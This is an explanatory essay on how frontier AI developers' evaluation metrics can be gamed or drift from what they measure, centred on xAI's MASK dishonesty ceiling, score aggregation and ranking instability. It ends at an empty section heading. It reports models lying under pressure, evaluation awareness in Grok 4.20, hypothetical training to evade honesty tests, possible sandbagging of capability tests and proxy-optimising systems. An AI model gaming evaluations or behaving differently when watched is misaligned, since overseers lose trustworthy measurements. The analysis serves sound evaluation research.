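# How AI Developers' Own Evaluation Metrics Are Gamed or Drift From What They Measure

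## From a property to a target: the parts of a metric and how they fail

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish the results, usually in a document called a model card or system card. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as write software or find security holes. Others measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or tells the truth under pressure. Many companies also base decisions on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published policies for doing this. The developer generally picks the test, runs it, and announces whether the result is good enough.

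A company can keep every promise in such a policy and still release a model that lacks the quality the promises were about. Three terms help explain how. The property is what one wants to know about a model or a company, such as honesty or the speed of AI progress. The metric is the full procedure that turns test results into a number, including the rules for combining results, replacing old tests and filling gaps. The target is a value of the metric that a developer promises to reach, to stay under, or to act on when a model crosses it. Nobody observes the property directly, so readers learn about it only through the metric, and people chose every part of that procedure.

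### One target, taken apart

In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI, the company behind the Grok models, required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a condition of deploying a model. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method. Turning xAI's concern into that number involves six choices.

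The first part of a metric is the property to be measured. The passage concerns loss of control, the risk that people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive may raise this risk, so it set out to measure honesty, which is easier to test than loss of control but is a different thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticized the target for this reason, arguing that the honesty benchmark MASK bears on almost none of the catastrophic risk from a model with bad goals.

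The next part of a metric is its set of tasks. MASK consists of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* describes choosing situations where people expect honesty and a lie could deceive someone, such as professional communication and statistical reporting.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes scoring in three steps. The tester collects the model's answer in a scenario that gives it an incentive to lie, asks about the same matter in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two. An answer counts as a lie only if the model's stated beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them. A sincere mistake does not count as a lie, so the test does not simply reward knowledge.

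Aggregation, the combining of several results into one number, is simple here:

dishonesty rate = (questions with a consistent belief and an explicit contradiction) ÷ (all questions)

The formula weights every question equally, however serious the lie. If the model dodges a question, or states a different belief each time the tester asks, the result is recorded as neither a lie nor an honest answer. Those questions stay in the denominator, so they lower the dishonesty rate just as honest answers do.

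The last part is the threshold, one half. xAI gave no argument for choosing one half over, say, one tenth. In an omission that soon mattered, it also did not specify which version of a model has to pass, or with what instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation).

### What staying under the ceiling shows

The ceiling lasted about ten months. xAI repeated it word for word in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the first document in December. The current version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and does not include MASK or any numerical ceiling. The release decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

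The rates below come from the Grok 4 card and five later xAI cards: the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The company published the last two under its newer trading name, SpaceXAI. The figure for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, comes from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

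| Model and mode | Card or release | Test | Dishonesty rate | Ceiling then in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Aug 2025 | MASK | 43% | 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 2025 | MASK | 71.9% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Sept 2025 | MASK | 47% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | Sept 2025 | MASK | 63% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Nov 2025 | MASK | 49% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | Nov 2025 | MASK | 46% | 50% |
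| Grok 4.20, single agent | Apr 2026 | modified MASK | 27% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | Apr 2026 | modified MASK | no result | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | none |
| Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | none |

Infobae's *SpaceX AI de Elon Musk lanza Grok 4.7 con mejoras en programación* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.6's successor, Grok 4.7, in September.

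Two rows are over the ceiling, and xAI released both products anyway. Grok 4 Fast arguably passed, since it scored 47% with reasoning on, but it arguably also failed, since customers could switch reasoning off. The framework does not settle the point, and a target is a weak constraint on a company if honest readers can disagree about whether the company met it.

Read literally, the ceiling lets a model pass while lying on 499 questions out of 1,000. Dodged questions also count in the model's favour, so a model can pass by dodging more questions without giving more honest answers. For Grok 2, an older model, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives 63% lies, 14% honest answers, and 23% evasions and other cases. Suppose a developer trained that model to dodge some of the questions it now lies about, amounting to 14% of all questions. The lie rate would fall to 49%, under the ceiling,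 while honest answers stayed at 14%. When the model took a position, it would still be lying 78% of the time (49 out of 63).

The ceiling had some merit. MASK is a stress test in which every question pushes toward a lie, so a score of 43% does not mean that 43% of everyday answers are lies. The questions are public and the rule is short, which let outsiders notice the 63% and the 71.9%. Outsiders cannot check a company's overall judgment that way. xAI also does not appear to have dropped the ceiling to escape it, since Grok 4.20 had just scored 27%.

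The last rows are hard to compare with the rest because they use MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The change is defensible, because an actor reading a villain's lines is not lying. But SpaceXAI did not publish a rate under the old grading alongside the new one, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% comes from the model and how much from the grading. The company described the new figure as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result.

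### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in psychology in 1955, for traits such as intelligence and anxiety that no instrument measures directly. No single experiment establishes construct validity, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. The two that matter most here are that different tests of the same property agree and that a test does not respond strongly to some other property.

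In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with two tests that gave very different results. In the first, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, and the score is how often the model's answer changes. Grok 4.20 scored 4% and Grok 4 scored 7%. In the second, two users raise the same topic with opposite beliefs, and the score is how often the model gives them substantially different responses. Grok 4.20 scored 35% and Grok 4 scored 36%. In multi-agent mode, Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4 on the first test (3%) but worse on the second (38%). A company that promised "sycophancy below 10%" would meet that target on the first test and miss it by a wide margin on the second.

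Both tests may be working. Backing down on a fact and tailoring an opinion may be different habits with the same name. If so, it makes sense to name the narrower property in the target.

MASK is weaker on the other kind of evidence. xAI added a short instruction to Grok 4 Fast's system prompt to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. Without any change to the model itself, the dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. *The MASK Benchmark* reports a milder effect of the same sort, with an instruction to be honest improving honesty by about 12%. The score therefore depends partly on how well a model follows an instruction to be honest, and xAI offered better instruction-following as a possible reason for Grok 4.20's 27%.

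If the instruction is always present when people use the model, they do get fewer lies. But xAI noted that the prompt it deployed with Grok 4 Fast contained no such instruction. When xAI tested Grok 4.20 with system prompts that encourage misuse, the model complied in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4, and xAI attributed this increase to improved instruction-following too. The trait that may have lowered the dishonesty score also made the model easier to misuse, which is a serious flaw in a target meant to guard against loss of control.

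### Measurement error, drift and gaming

When a score and a property part company, the remedy depends on the cause.

Plain measurement error comes from chance or from mistakes in carrying out the measurement procedure. One such mistake affected xAI's refusal test, which contains harmful requests in six languages. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI staff discovered that earlier cards had reported results for the English prompts only. Grok 4 had been reported as answering 0% of the harmful requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without, and xAI warned that the old and new figures were not comparable. The remedy was to fix the settings and run the test again.

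The effect of chance on a score is harder to see. If we treat MASK's 1,000 questions as a sample of all the questions its makers might have written, the standard error of a measured rate p is √(p(1 − p)/1000). For Grok 4.1's rate of 49%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 52%. That interval includes the ceiling. More questions would narrow the interval, and a stricter rule could require all of it to lie below the ceiling.

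Drift occurs when a score gradually stops tracking the property it is meant to measure as models, tests or rules change, even if nobody makes a mistake. MASK's scenarios are public, so later models may be trained on them. Products can also change so that an existing test no longer fits them. Grok 4.20 can run as a team of cooperating agents, and xAI reported no MASK result for that mode because the test has to override the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions each agent receives. Rerunning an old test does not fix drift. Evaluators have to check periodically whether the score still tracks the property, and keep some tests unchanged (anchor tests) so that old and new scores remain comparable.

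Gaming means changing the score without changing the property in the way the score implies. A developer could add the honesty instruction for the test run and leave it out of the product, or test both modes and publish only the better result. (xAI did neither with Grok 4 Fast; it published all four figures.) Gaming can also be unintentional. A team that tries five prompts and keeps the one with the best result has gamed its metric, even if it thinks of this as tuning. Adding more questions doesn't help, because it only makes a misleading number more precise. It does help to limit the developer's choices by fixing the recipe before anyone sees results, using a held-out test that played no part in training or in choosing between model versions, and letting outsiders run it.

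### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version works as a warning but does not explain what goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

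The regressional variant needs nothing except selection. Suppose a developer has many candidate versions of a model and each one's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error:

score = property + error

Let both parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer picks a version that scored 3, which about one candidate in sixty will reach. Since property and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, the best guess splits the score equally between them:

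expected property = 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5

Half of the high score is luck, so the expected score on a fresh test with new errors is 1.5. With an error variance of 0.25, the expected property would be 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4, so the expected drop is smaller when the test is more reliable. The high scorer is still the best bet among the candidates, but its score likely overstates the property.

Selection does more harm when a metric has a pass threshold. Suppose a model passes if it lies on fewer than 50% of the questions in a test, and a developer has five versions that would each lie on 52% of all possible MASK-style questions. If the developer tests each version on its own fresh set of 1,000 questions, each has about a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the developer can release that version and report in good faith that it passed.

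In the extremal variant, the score tracks the property over the ordinary range but not at extreme values, which nobody had examined before. Among ordinary models, a lower MASK dishonesty rate probably goes with more honesty. But training hard to push the rate toward zero could produce a model that dodges every question, or one with no consistent beliefs. Both would score 0% by the formula above, and either may be easier to produce than an honest model.

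The causal variant arises when somebody acts on a sign of the property, expecting the property to follow. After adding its honesty instruction to Grok 4, xAI noticed that the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned acting honestly. A developer might find that models that write such remarks lie less, and then reward a model for writing them. The model would write more of these remarks but might not lie less, because the remarks may have been a by-product of whatever made the earlier models honest.

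In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals knows or can guess how the metric works. That agent may be the developer or the model. xAI acknowledged in its first framework that a system able to recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, may change its behaviour, intentionally or not. In audits of Grok 4.20, the model voiced such awareness at a rate of 9%, and xAI pointed out that it might also have been aware at other times without saying so. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its score measures only its behaviour under that suspicion. A later section covers how models come to fit a test during training.

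### The incentive can point either way

So far the developer has wanted its model to score well, but on tests of dangerous capabilities it benefits from a low score. Under safety policies of the kind that METR surveyed, a developer must add protections if its model crosses a capability threshold, and those protections take time and money. The same is true of thresholds on the speed of AI progress, where a low measurement postpones whatever the developer promised to do if progress was fast.

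Developers often report that their models score below a safety threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* states that none of the models it covers reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. SpaceXAI states that Grok 4.6 scores below its framework's safety thresholds on dual-use biological and chemical knowledge, which serves both medicine and weapons, but the framework in force gives no number for those thresholds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4.6 answered 67.4% correctly, about three times the 22% that xAI had earlier quoted for human experts. The model may well be safe to release, since protections also count, but readers cannot tell what score would have been too high.

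None of this is evidence that either company held its scores down, but it does change what a reviewer should look for. The worry with a dishonesty rate is that the developer made the test too easy to pass, whereas with a danger threshold it is that the developer did not try hard enough to make the model succeed. The developer may have allowed too few attempts, withheld useful tools, or left the safety training in place so that refusals show up as inability. SpaceXAI guards against the last of these by running its capability tests without its production safeguards.

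A single test can also give a developer reasons to want both a high score and a low one. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI treats the result as a measure of offensive ability, but it also publishes Grok 4.6's 79.7% in a ranking against rival models, where a higher place looks better to customers. Which incentive is stronger depends on the consequences the developer has attached to the score. If a high score triggers no duty, the wish to look capable is probably stronger, and the published figure is more likely to be a fair estimate of what the model can do.

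## Combining results into one number

xAI's honesty ceiling rested on a single test. Most metrics draw on several, so somebody has to decide how the results add up. The two sycophancy tests in the Grok 4.20 card show why this is awkward: averaging the rates of 4% and 35% gives 19.5%, a figure that describes neither habit. But a promise to stay under a limit needs some number to compare with the limit.

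To combine several results into one number, the designer of a metric normalises them (puts them on a common scale), gives each one a weight, and picks a formula. Any of these steps can change which model scores highest.

### Putting results on a common scale

Tests report accuracy, seconds, dollars and many other things, and even two percentages may not be comparable. Suppose model P answers 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test with four options and 50% on a test with open answers, while model Q gets 60% and 62%. The plain averages are 60% for P and 61% for Q. Guessing alone earns 25% on the first test, however, so an evaluator might rescale it to run from chance to perfect:

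rescaled score = (score − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25)

P's 70% becomes 60% and Q's 60% becomes 46.7%. The averages are now 55% for P and 54.3% for Q, so P now leads instead of Q. Both methods are defensible, so a developer who chooses between them after seeing the results can justify either ranking.

Another common method sets the lowest score in a group of models to 0 and the highest to 1. The scale then depends on which models are in the group. If the models score between 80% and 90% on a test, a lead of 5 points covers half the scale. If a weak model that scores 40% is added, the same lead covers a tenth of it. The test then counts for much less in the final index, although its official weight is the same.

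Units can also act as hidden weights that nobody chose. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares ways of totalling the electricity that models use on a suite of seven tests. In a simple sum, the programming test LiveCodeBench accounts for 27–36% of the variation between set-ups, while IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, accounts for 3–7%. With a geometric mean, explained below, each test contributes between 9% and 20%, which is much closer to equal shares. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so either method would have worked for a league table. The choice matters more for a target, because a developer that promised to cut the sum would probably gain far more from shorter programming answers than from anything it did on IFEval.

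### What a weight does

*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a statistical study of composite indicators, found that a component with a weight of 30% hardly ever accounts for 30% of the result, though readers tend to assume it does. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how many points gained on one component make up for points lost on the other. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, one point gained on the first makes up for two points lost on the second. How much a component contributes to the differences between models depends on the weights and also on how widely the components' scores spread and how closely they move together.

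Suppose an index gives equal weight to two uncorrelated components, and scores across models have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first and 2 points on the second. The first component then accounts for 400/404, or 99%, of the variance in the index. A test can become like the second component through saturation, when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. An honesty test could lose nearly all its influence on an index this way, even if its weight stayed the same.

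Correlation between components has a similar effect. If an index averages two coding tests that nearly always agree and one honesty test, coding makes up two thirds of it, even if the designer had three separate qualities in mind. *Ratings and rankings* also examined whether designers could get the influence they wanted by choosing different weights. In most cases, the correlations between components meant that no set of non-negative weights would work. A developer can at least publish each component's measured influence next to its official weight. Some indices avoid hand-picked weights by using item response models, which estimate the difficulty of each test from the results.

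### How far a strength makes up for a weakness

The choice of formula settles how much compensation the metric allows, meaning how far a high result on one component makes up for a low result on another. One family of formulas, the power means, covers the usual options:

combined score = (Σ w·x^r)^(1/r)

Here each x is a component score above zero, each w is its weight, the weights add up to 1, and r is a number that the designer picks. Three values of r give familiar results:

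- At r = 1 the exponents disappear and the formula becomes Σ w·x, the arithmetic mean.
- As r approaches 0, x^r gets close to 1 + r·ln x, so the sum gets close to 1 + r·Σ w·ln x. Raising that to the power 1/r gives exp(Σ w·ln x) in the limit. This is the geometric mean, the product of the scores with each raised to its weight.
- As r approaches −∞, only the lowest score matters. To see this, divide every score by the lowest one, m, and move m outside the brackets. Any ratio above 1 vanishes when raised to a hugely negative power. What remains inside is the weight of the lowest score, and that weight raised to 1/r approaches 1. The result is m, the minimum.

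Suppose a developer tests two models for truthfulness, for refusal of harmful requests, and for resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the model reads. Model A scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. Model B scores 0.75 on all three. With equal weights, the formulas give:

| Formula | r | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.767 | 0.750 |
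| Geometric mean | approaching 0 | 0.712 | 0.750 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Minimum | approaching −∞ | 0.400 | 0.750 |

If the target is an arithmetic mean of 0.76, only model A passes, even though an attacker can hijack it more than half the time. The two models tie at r ≈ 0.67, so a modest change from the arithmetic mean can reverse their order.

The exponent also determines how much a gain on one component counts relative to the same gain on another. A small gain on a component raises the combined score in proportion to w·x^(r−1). For model A, a point of hijacking resistance therefore adds as much to the combined score as a point of truthfulness under the arithmetic mean, 2.4 times as much under the geometric mean, and 5.6 times as much under the harmonic mean.

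*A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), which deals with measures of national wellbeing, points out that an arithmetic mean lets a country make up for breaking a hard limit, such as an environmental ceiling, by doing well elsewhere. The OECD's Better Life Index uses this kind of average. When AI developers average a safety requirement with other results, a model can likewise make up for failing it by scoring well on the rest.

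The minimum also has a drawback, since it ignores every improvement outside the worst component. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate long videos, uses the geometric mean for this reason. As an example, it compares scores of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) with scores of (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both sets have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335.

A geometric mean is zero if any component is zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the power-mean family to published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas of human-like ability. GPT-5 gets 58% by the arithmetic mean, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. It had scored zero on storing long-term memories, and Fourati replaced that zero with a floor of one millionth to keep the geometric mean above zero. The 16% depends heavily on that choice. With ten components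 and one zero, a floor a thousand times smaller divides the geometric mean by 1000^(1/10), or about 2. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a composite score for how efficiently organisations use AI models, has a floor of that size, one billionth, which would have cut GPT-5's score to about 8%. When a component can be zero, the designer needs to justify the floor as carefully as the weights.

*The Token Efficiency Index* also suggests an easy check: compute both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. If the rankings are similar, the choice of formula matters little. If an organisation drops sharply under the geometric mean, its good arithmetic average depended on high scores offsetting a real weakness.

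### When compensation is a question of fact

In a safety index, r reflects a judgment about which weaknesses are tolerable. In other metrics, such as the speed of AI research, r depends on a fact that someone has to estimate, which is how much strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers also think, write, plan experiments and talk to one another, so this does not mean that their research went 8 times as fast.

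In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated what it does mean. His quantity is researcher uplift, the factor by which researchers would have to speed up at everything they do to match the benefit they get from AI. His simplest model is a weighted geometric mean:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

The weight β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same, uplift is 8^β. Kwa used β = 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, which gives an uplift of 2.83. A share of 0.3 would give 1.87. If a company had promised to act once AI doubled its researchers' output, whether it had reached that point would depend on this share, which outsiders can only guess.

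The geometric mean also builds in an assumption about substitution. Economists describe how easily one kind of work can stand in for another with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. If g is the factor by which AI speeds up each hour of coding, and researchers divide their time sensibly, then:

uplift = (β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β))^(1/(σ−1))

This is the power mean of g and 1, with r = σ − 1. It matters a great deal here whether the figure of 8 refers to code per hour of coding or to total code, as these results for β = 0.5 show:

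| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster per hour | Uplift if total code is 8 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 3.07 |

The assumption about substitution determines the result when the input is an hourly speed-up, but hardly matters when the input is total code, which is what Anthropic reported, because total code already reflects how researchers reallocated their time. If other work is a bottleneck (σ = 0.5), researchers spend less time coding and need an hourly speed-up of about 23 to produce 8 times the code. If code substitutes well for other work (σ = 2), they code most of the day and need a speed-up of only 4.8. The higher hourly speed-up in the first case nearly cancels out the effect of weaker substitution. Kwa notes that this is partly luck, since the cancellation is closest when output grows by a factor of e²,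 about 7.4.

Kwa is less sure that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, roughly 1.83 times as many by the central estimate. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above 2. His colleague Nate Rush objected to drawing so much from one metric and suggested that the real increase in code might be nearer 2.5 times, which would give an uplift of 1.58 at β = 0.5.

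The overall pace of AI progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion to combine labour and computing power in another geometric mean, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.77, and an uplift of 1.87 by a factor of 1.41. Doubling overall progress would require an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa considers this compatible with his estimate because the two figures measure different things.

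### Rankings depend on who else is ranked

Some benchmarks avoid the problem of scales by using only the models' rank order on each test. A popular method is the mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all opponents and tests. HELM, a large public suite of language-model tests, ranks models this way.

Model A from the earlier example beats model B on two of the three tests, so A's win rate is 0.667 and B's is 0.333. A larger comparison also includes models C and D, which score 0.60 and 0.50 respectively on every test. Both do worse than B on all three tests and beat A only at resisting hijacking.

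| Test | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | A, B, C, D |
| Refusal of harmful requests | A, B, C, D |
| Resistance to hijacking | B, C, D, A |

Each model now has nine comparisons. A wins six, so its win rate is still 0.667. B wins seven, which raises its win rate to 0.778 and puts it first. Neither A nor B has changed, and nobody would choose C or D over B. A developer that publishes a ranking chooses which models to include, and adding two of its own outdated models could have the same effect as adding C and D.

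*Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which applies voting rules to benchmarks, warns that submitting a new system to a leaderboard can change the order of the systems already on it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for this effect in HELM's results on 57 school and university subjects. They ranked 15 models on accuracy, speed and length of answer, and averaged the three ranks. In high-school world history, adding the weak model Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

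Combining metrics by majority vote can fail to produce a winner. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. If each metric gets one vote, every model loses to another by two votes to one. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles and found that 51 subjects had at least one.

There is a theorem behind these cases. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for merging individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, carried the result over to benchmarks by treating the tests as voters and the models as candidates. With at least three tests and three models, no rank-based benchmark can do all of the following:

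- prevent any single test from dictating the ranking;
- put one model above another whenever every test does so;
- order two models using only how the tests order those two;
- handle any combination of rankings that the tests might produce.

The mean win rate breaks the third condition.

### Broad coverage makes a ranking fragile

Arrow's theorem does not apply to benchmarks that average actual scores, and it does not show how bad the problem is in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured diversity and sensitivity on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs between tests, from 0 (every test gives the same order) to 1 (the orders look random). Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after a change that should not matter.

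For the win-rate benchmarks, the researchers searched for the set of lower-ranked models that, when added, would most change the order of the top fifth. On more than half of these benchmarks, adding such models could move at least one of the top models by half the length of the list or more.

For the benchmarks that average test scores, they imagined replacing some of a test's answer key with random answers. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test without changing their order. It has the same effect on the average as lowering the test's weight, so their sensitivity figure measures how far someone could reorder the models by changing the weights.

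More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Among benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that swapped places. Choosing the right weights could swap 54% of model pairs on OpenLLM, a public leaderboard with a diversity of 0.82, but only 11% on GLUE, an older set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.16. Even if no OpenLLM test could have more than twice the weight of another, some model could move 45% of the way through the ranking. For win-rate benchmarks, the correlation was 0.61, and Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing scores may have weakened it.

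The theorem about rankings is proven, but the trade-off between diversity and stability is an observed pattern. The sensitivity figures are worst cases found by computer search, and a designer who picks weights in good faith would rarely hit on them. These figures matter more when the developer picks the weights after seeing the results. A broad index covers a broad property better, but it also leaves more room to pick weights that way.

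Gordienko and colleagues reply that real test results are less chaotic than Arrow's theorem allows for. They describe conditions under which majority voting gives a consistent ranking. One condition is that the models can be lined up, say from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks models highest at one point on the line and lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. A designer can check for this condition before trusting a ranking.

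### Effort goes to the cheapest component

So far the models have stayed fixed while the metric varied. A developer with a target to reach will also change its models, and the formula for combining results affects what the developer tries to improve.

Suppose the team behind model A wants to raise its index. A week of work can raise truthfulness by one point or resistance to hijacking, the weaker component, by a fifth of a point. Under the arithmetic mean, a week on truthfulness raises the index five times as much as a week on resistance. Under the geometric mean, a point of resistance adds 2.4 times as much as a point of truthfulness, but it also takes five times as long to gain, so the team still works on truthfulness. Under the harmonic mean the factor is 5.6, so the team works on resistance instead. A designer who wants the formula to direct effort therefore needs a rough idea of how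 much work improvements take, because a small penalty for imbalance may change the ranking without changing what the team works on.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the related case in which the metric leaves out part of the job. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover. In the economists' model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, so rewarding one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even though some tasks can be measured well and workers respond strongly to pay.

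By this reasoning, a developer should be wary of tying bonuses to a safety index that omits something important. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A team that works on unusual failures would then not have to divide its time between that work and raising a benchmark score.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends the argument to an AI system that optimises an incomplete goal with limited resources. It proves that if the system settles on a final state, everything the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources for something the goal includes, and score higher.

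Their example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the best total is 20, with 5 for each. If no value can fall below zero, a system that optimises only the first two raises each of those to 7.07 and reduces the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. If each value had started at 4, for a total of 16, the system would have left people worse off while its own score rose from 8 to 14.1.

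Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the losses have no limit. The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition has two flaws. It guarantees harm only if the neglected quantities can fall far enough, and it excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do harm there too. He proposes a simpler test, under which optimising the metric for long enough will do harm if something outside the metric is above its minimum today and driving it to the minimum would leave us worse off than we are now. Neth stresses that this result concerns the long run. A good proxy may improve things for a while, and the result does not show how soon the harm will occur.

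### One index or a profile of scores

The alternative to an index is a profile, which lists the component scores side by side. Averaging the scores into an index reduces noise. The average of ten independent tests, each with MASK's standard error of 1.6 percentage points, would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. An index also makes selective reporting harder, because a developer with ten separate scores can announce only the best two. Requiring a model to pass every component is stricter than it seems. A good model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all.

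One argument for reporting a profile of separate results is that an average can hide poor performance on one type of task. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an invented law firm that wants to use an AI research assistant and will accept serious defects in up to 3% of reviewed memos. On one type of request, 1 memo in 200 (0.5%) is defective, and on another, 18 in 200 (9%) are. Reynolds judges each type separately, so the firm can use the assistant only for the first. If the firm pooled the results, and nine requests in ten were of the first type, the overall rate would be 1.35% and the assistant would pass for both.

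In the same example, a citation that leads nowhere is a "red line" that good work elsewhere cannot offset. Reynolds also keeps the lawyers' review time out of the defect score, because minutes and defects have no common scale. A weighted sum would require choosing how many minutes one defect is worth, and it seems better to leave that decision to the people who bear the consequences.

An average score can also stay steady while scores on individual questions change much more. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. The average therefore wouldn't show whether a model could reliably answer a particular kind of question.

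A single number can also hide disagreement about what is good. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) criticises OpenAI's 2022 announcement of InstructGPT for reducing varied human preferences to a single win rate, and Anthropic for combining helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy figure. Johnson would rather report the whole distribution. A win rate of 60% could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers the new model, or that 60% of people like it much better and 40% find it offensive, and these call for different decisions.

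Fourati tries to keep a single number without committing to one formula by averaging the power mean over every exponent r from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. The method exposes uneven ability, but it replaces the choice of r with a choice of range and still needs an awkward floor for scores of zero.

How much an index can hide depends mostly on how the developer uses it. An index with published components works very well for following a trend over several years, since readers who dislike the weights or the exponent can recompute it with their own. The case for a profile is stronger when the developer is deciding whether to release a model, because one severe weakness may be all an attacker needs, and a profile shows model A's 0.40, which an index of 0.767 hides. A developer can also use an index to track overall progress and set separate minimum scores for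 the failures it would never accept in exchange for gains elsewhere.

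## Replacing a test, a grader or the thing measured

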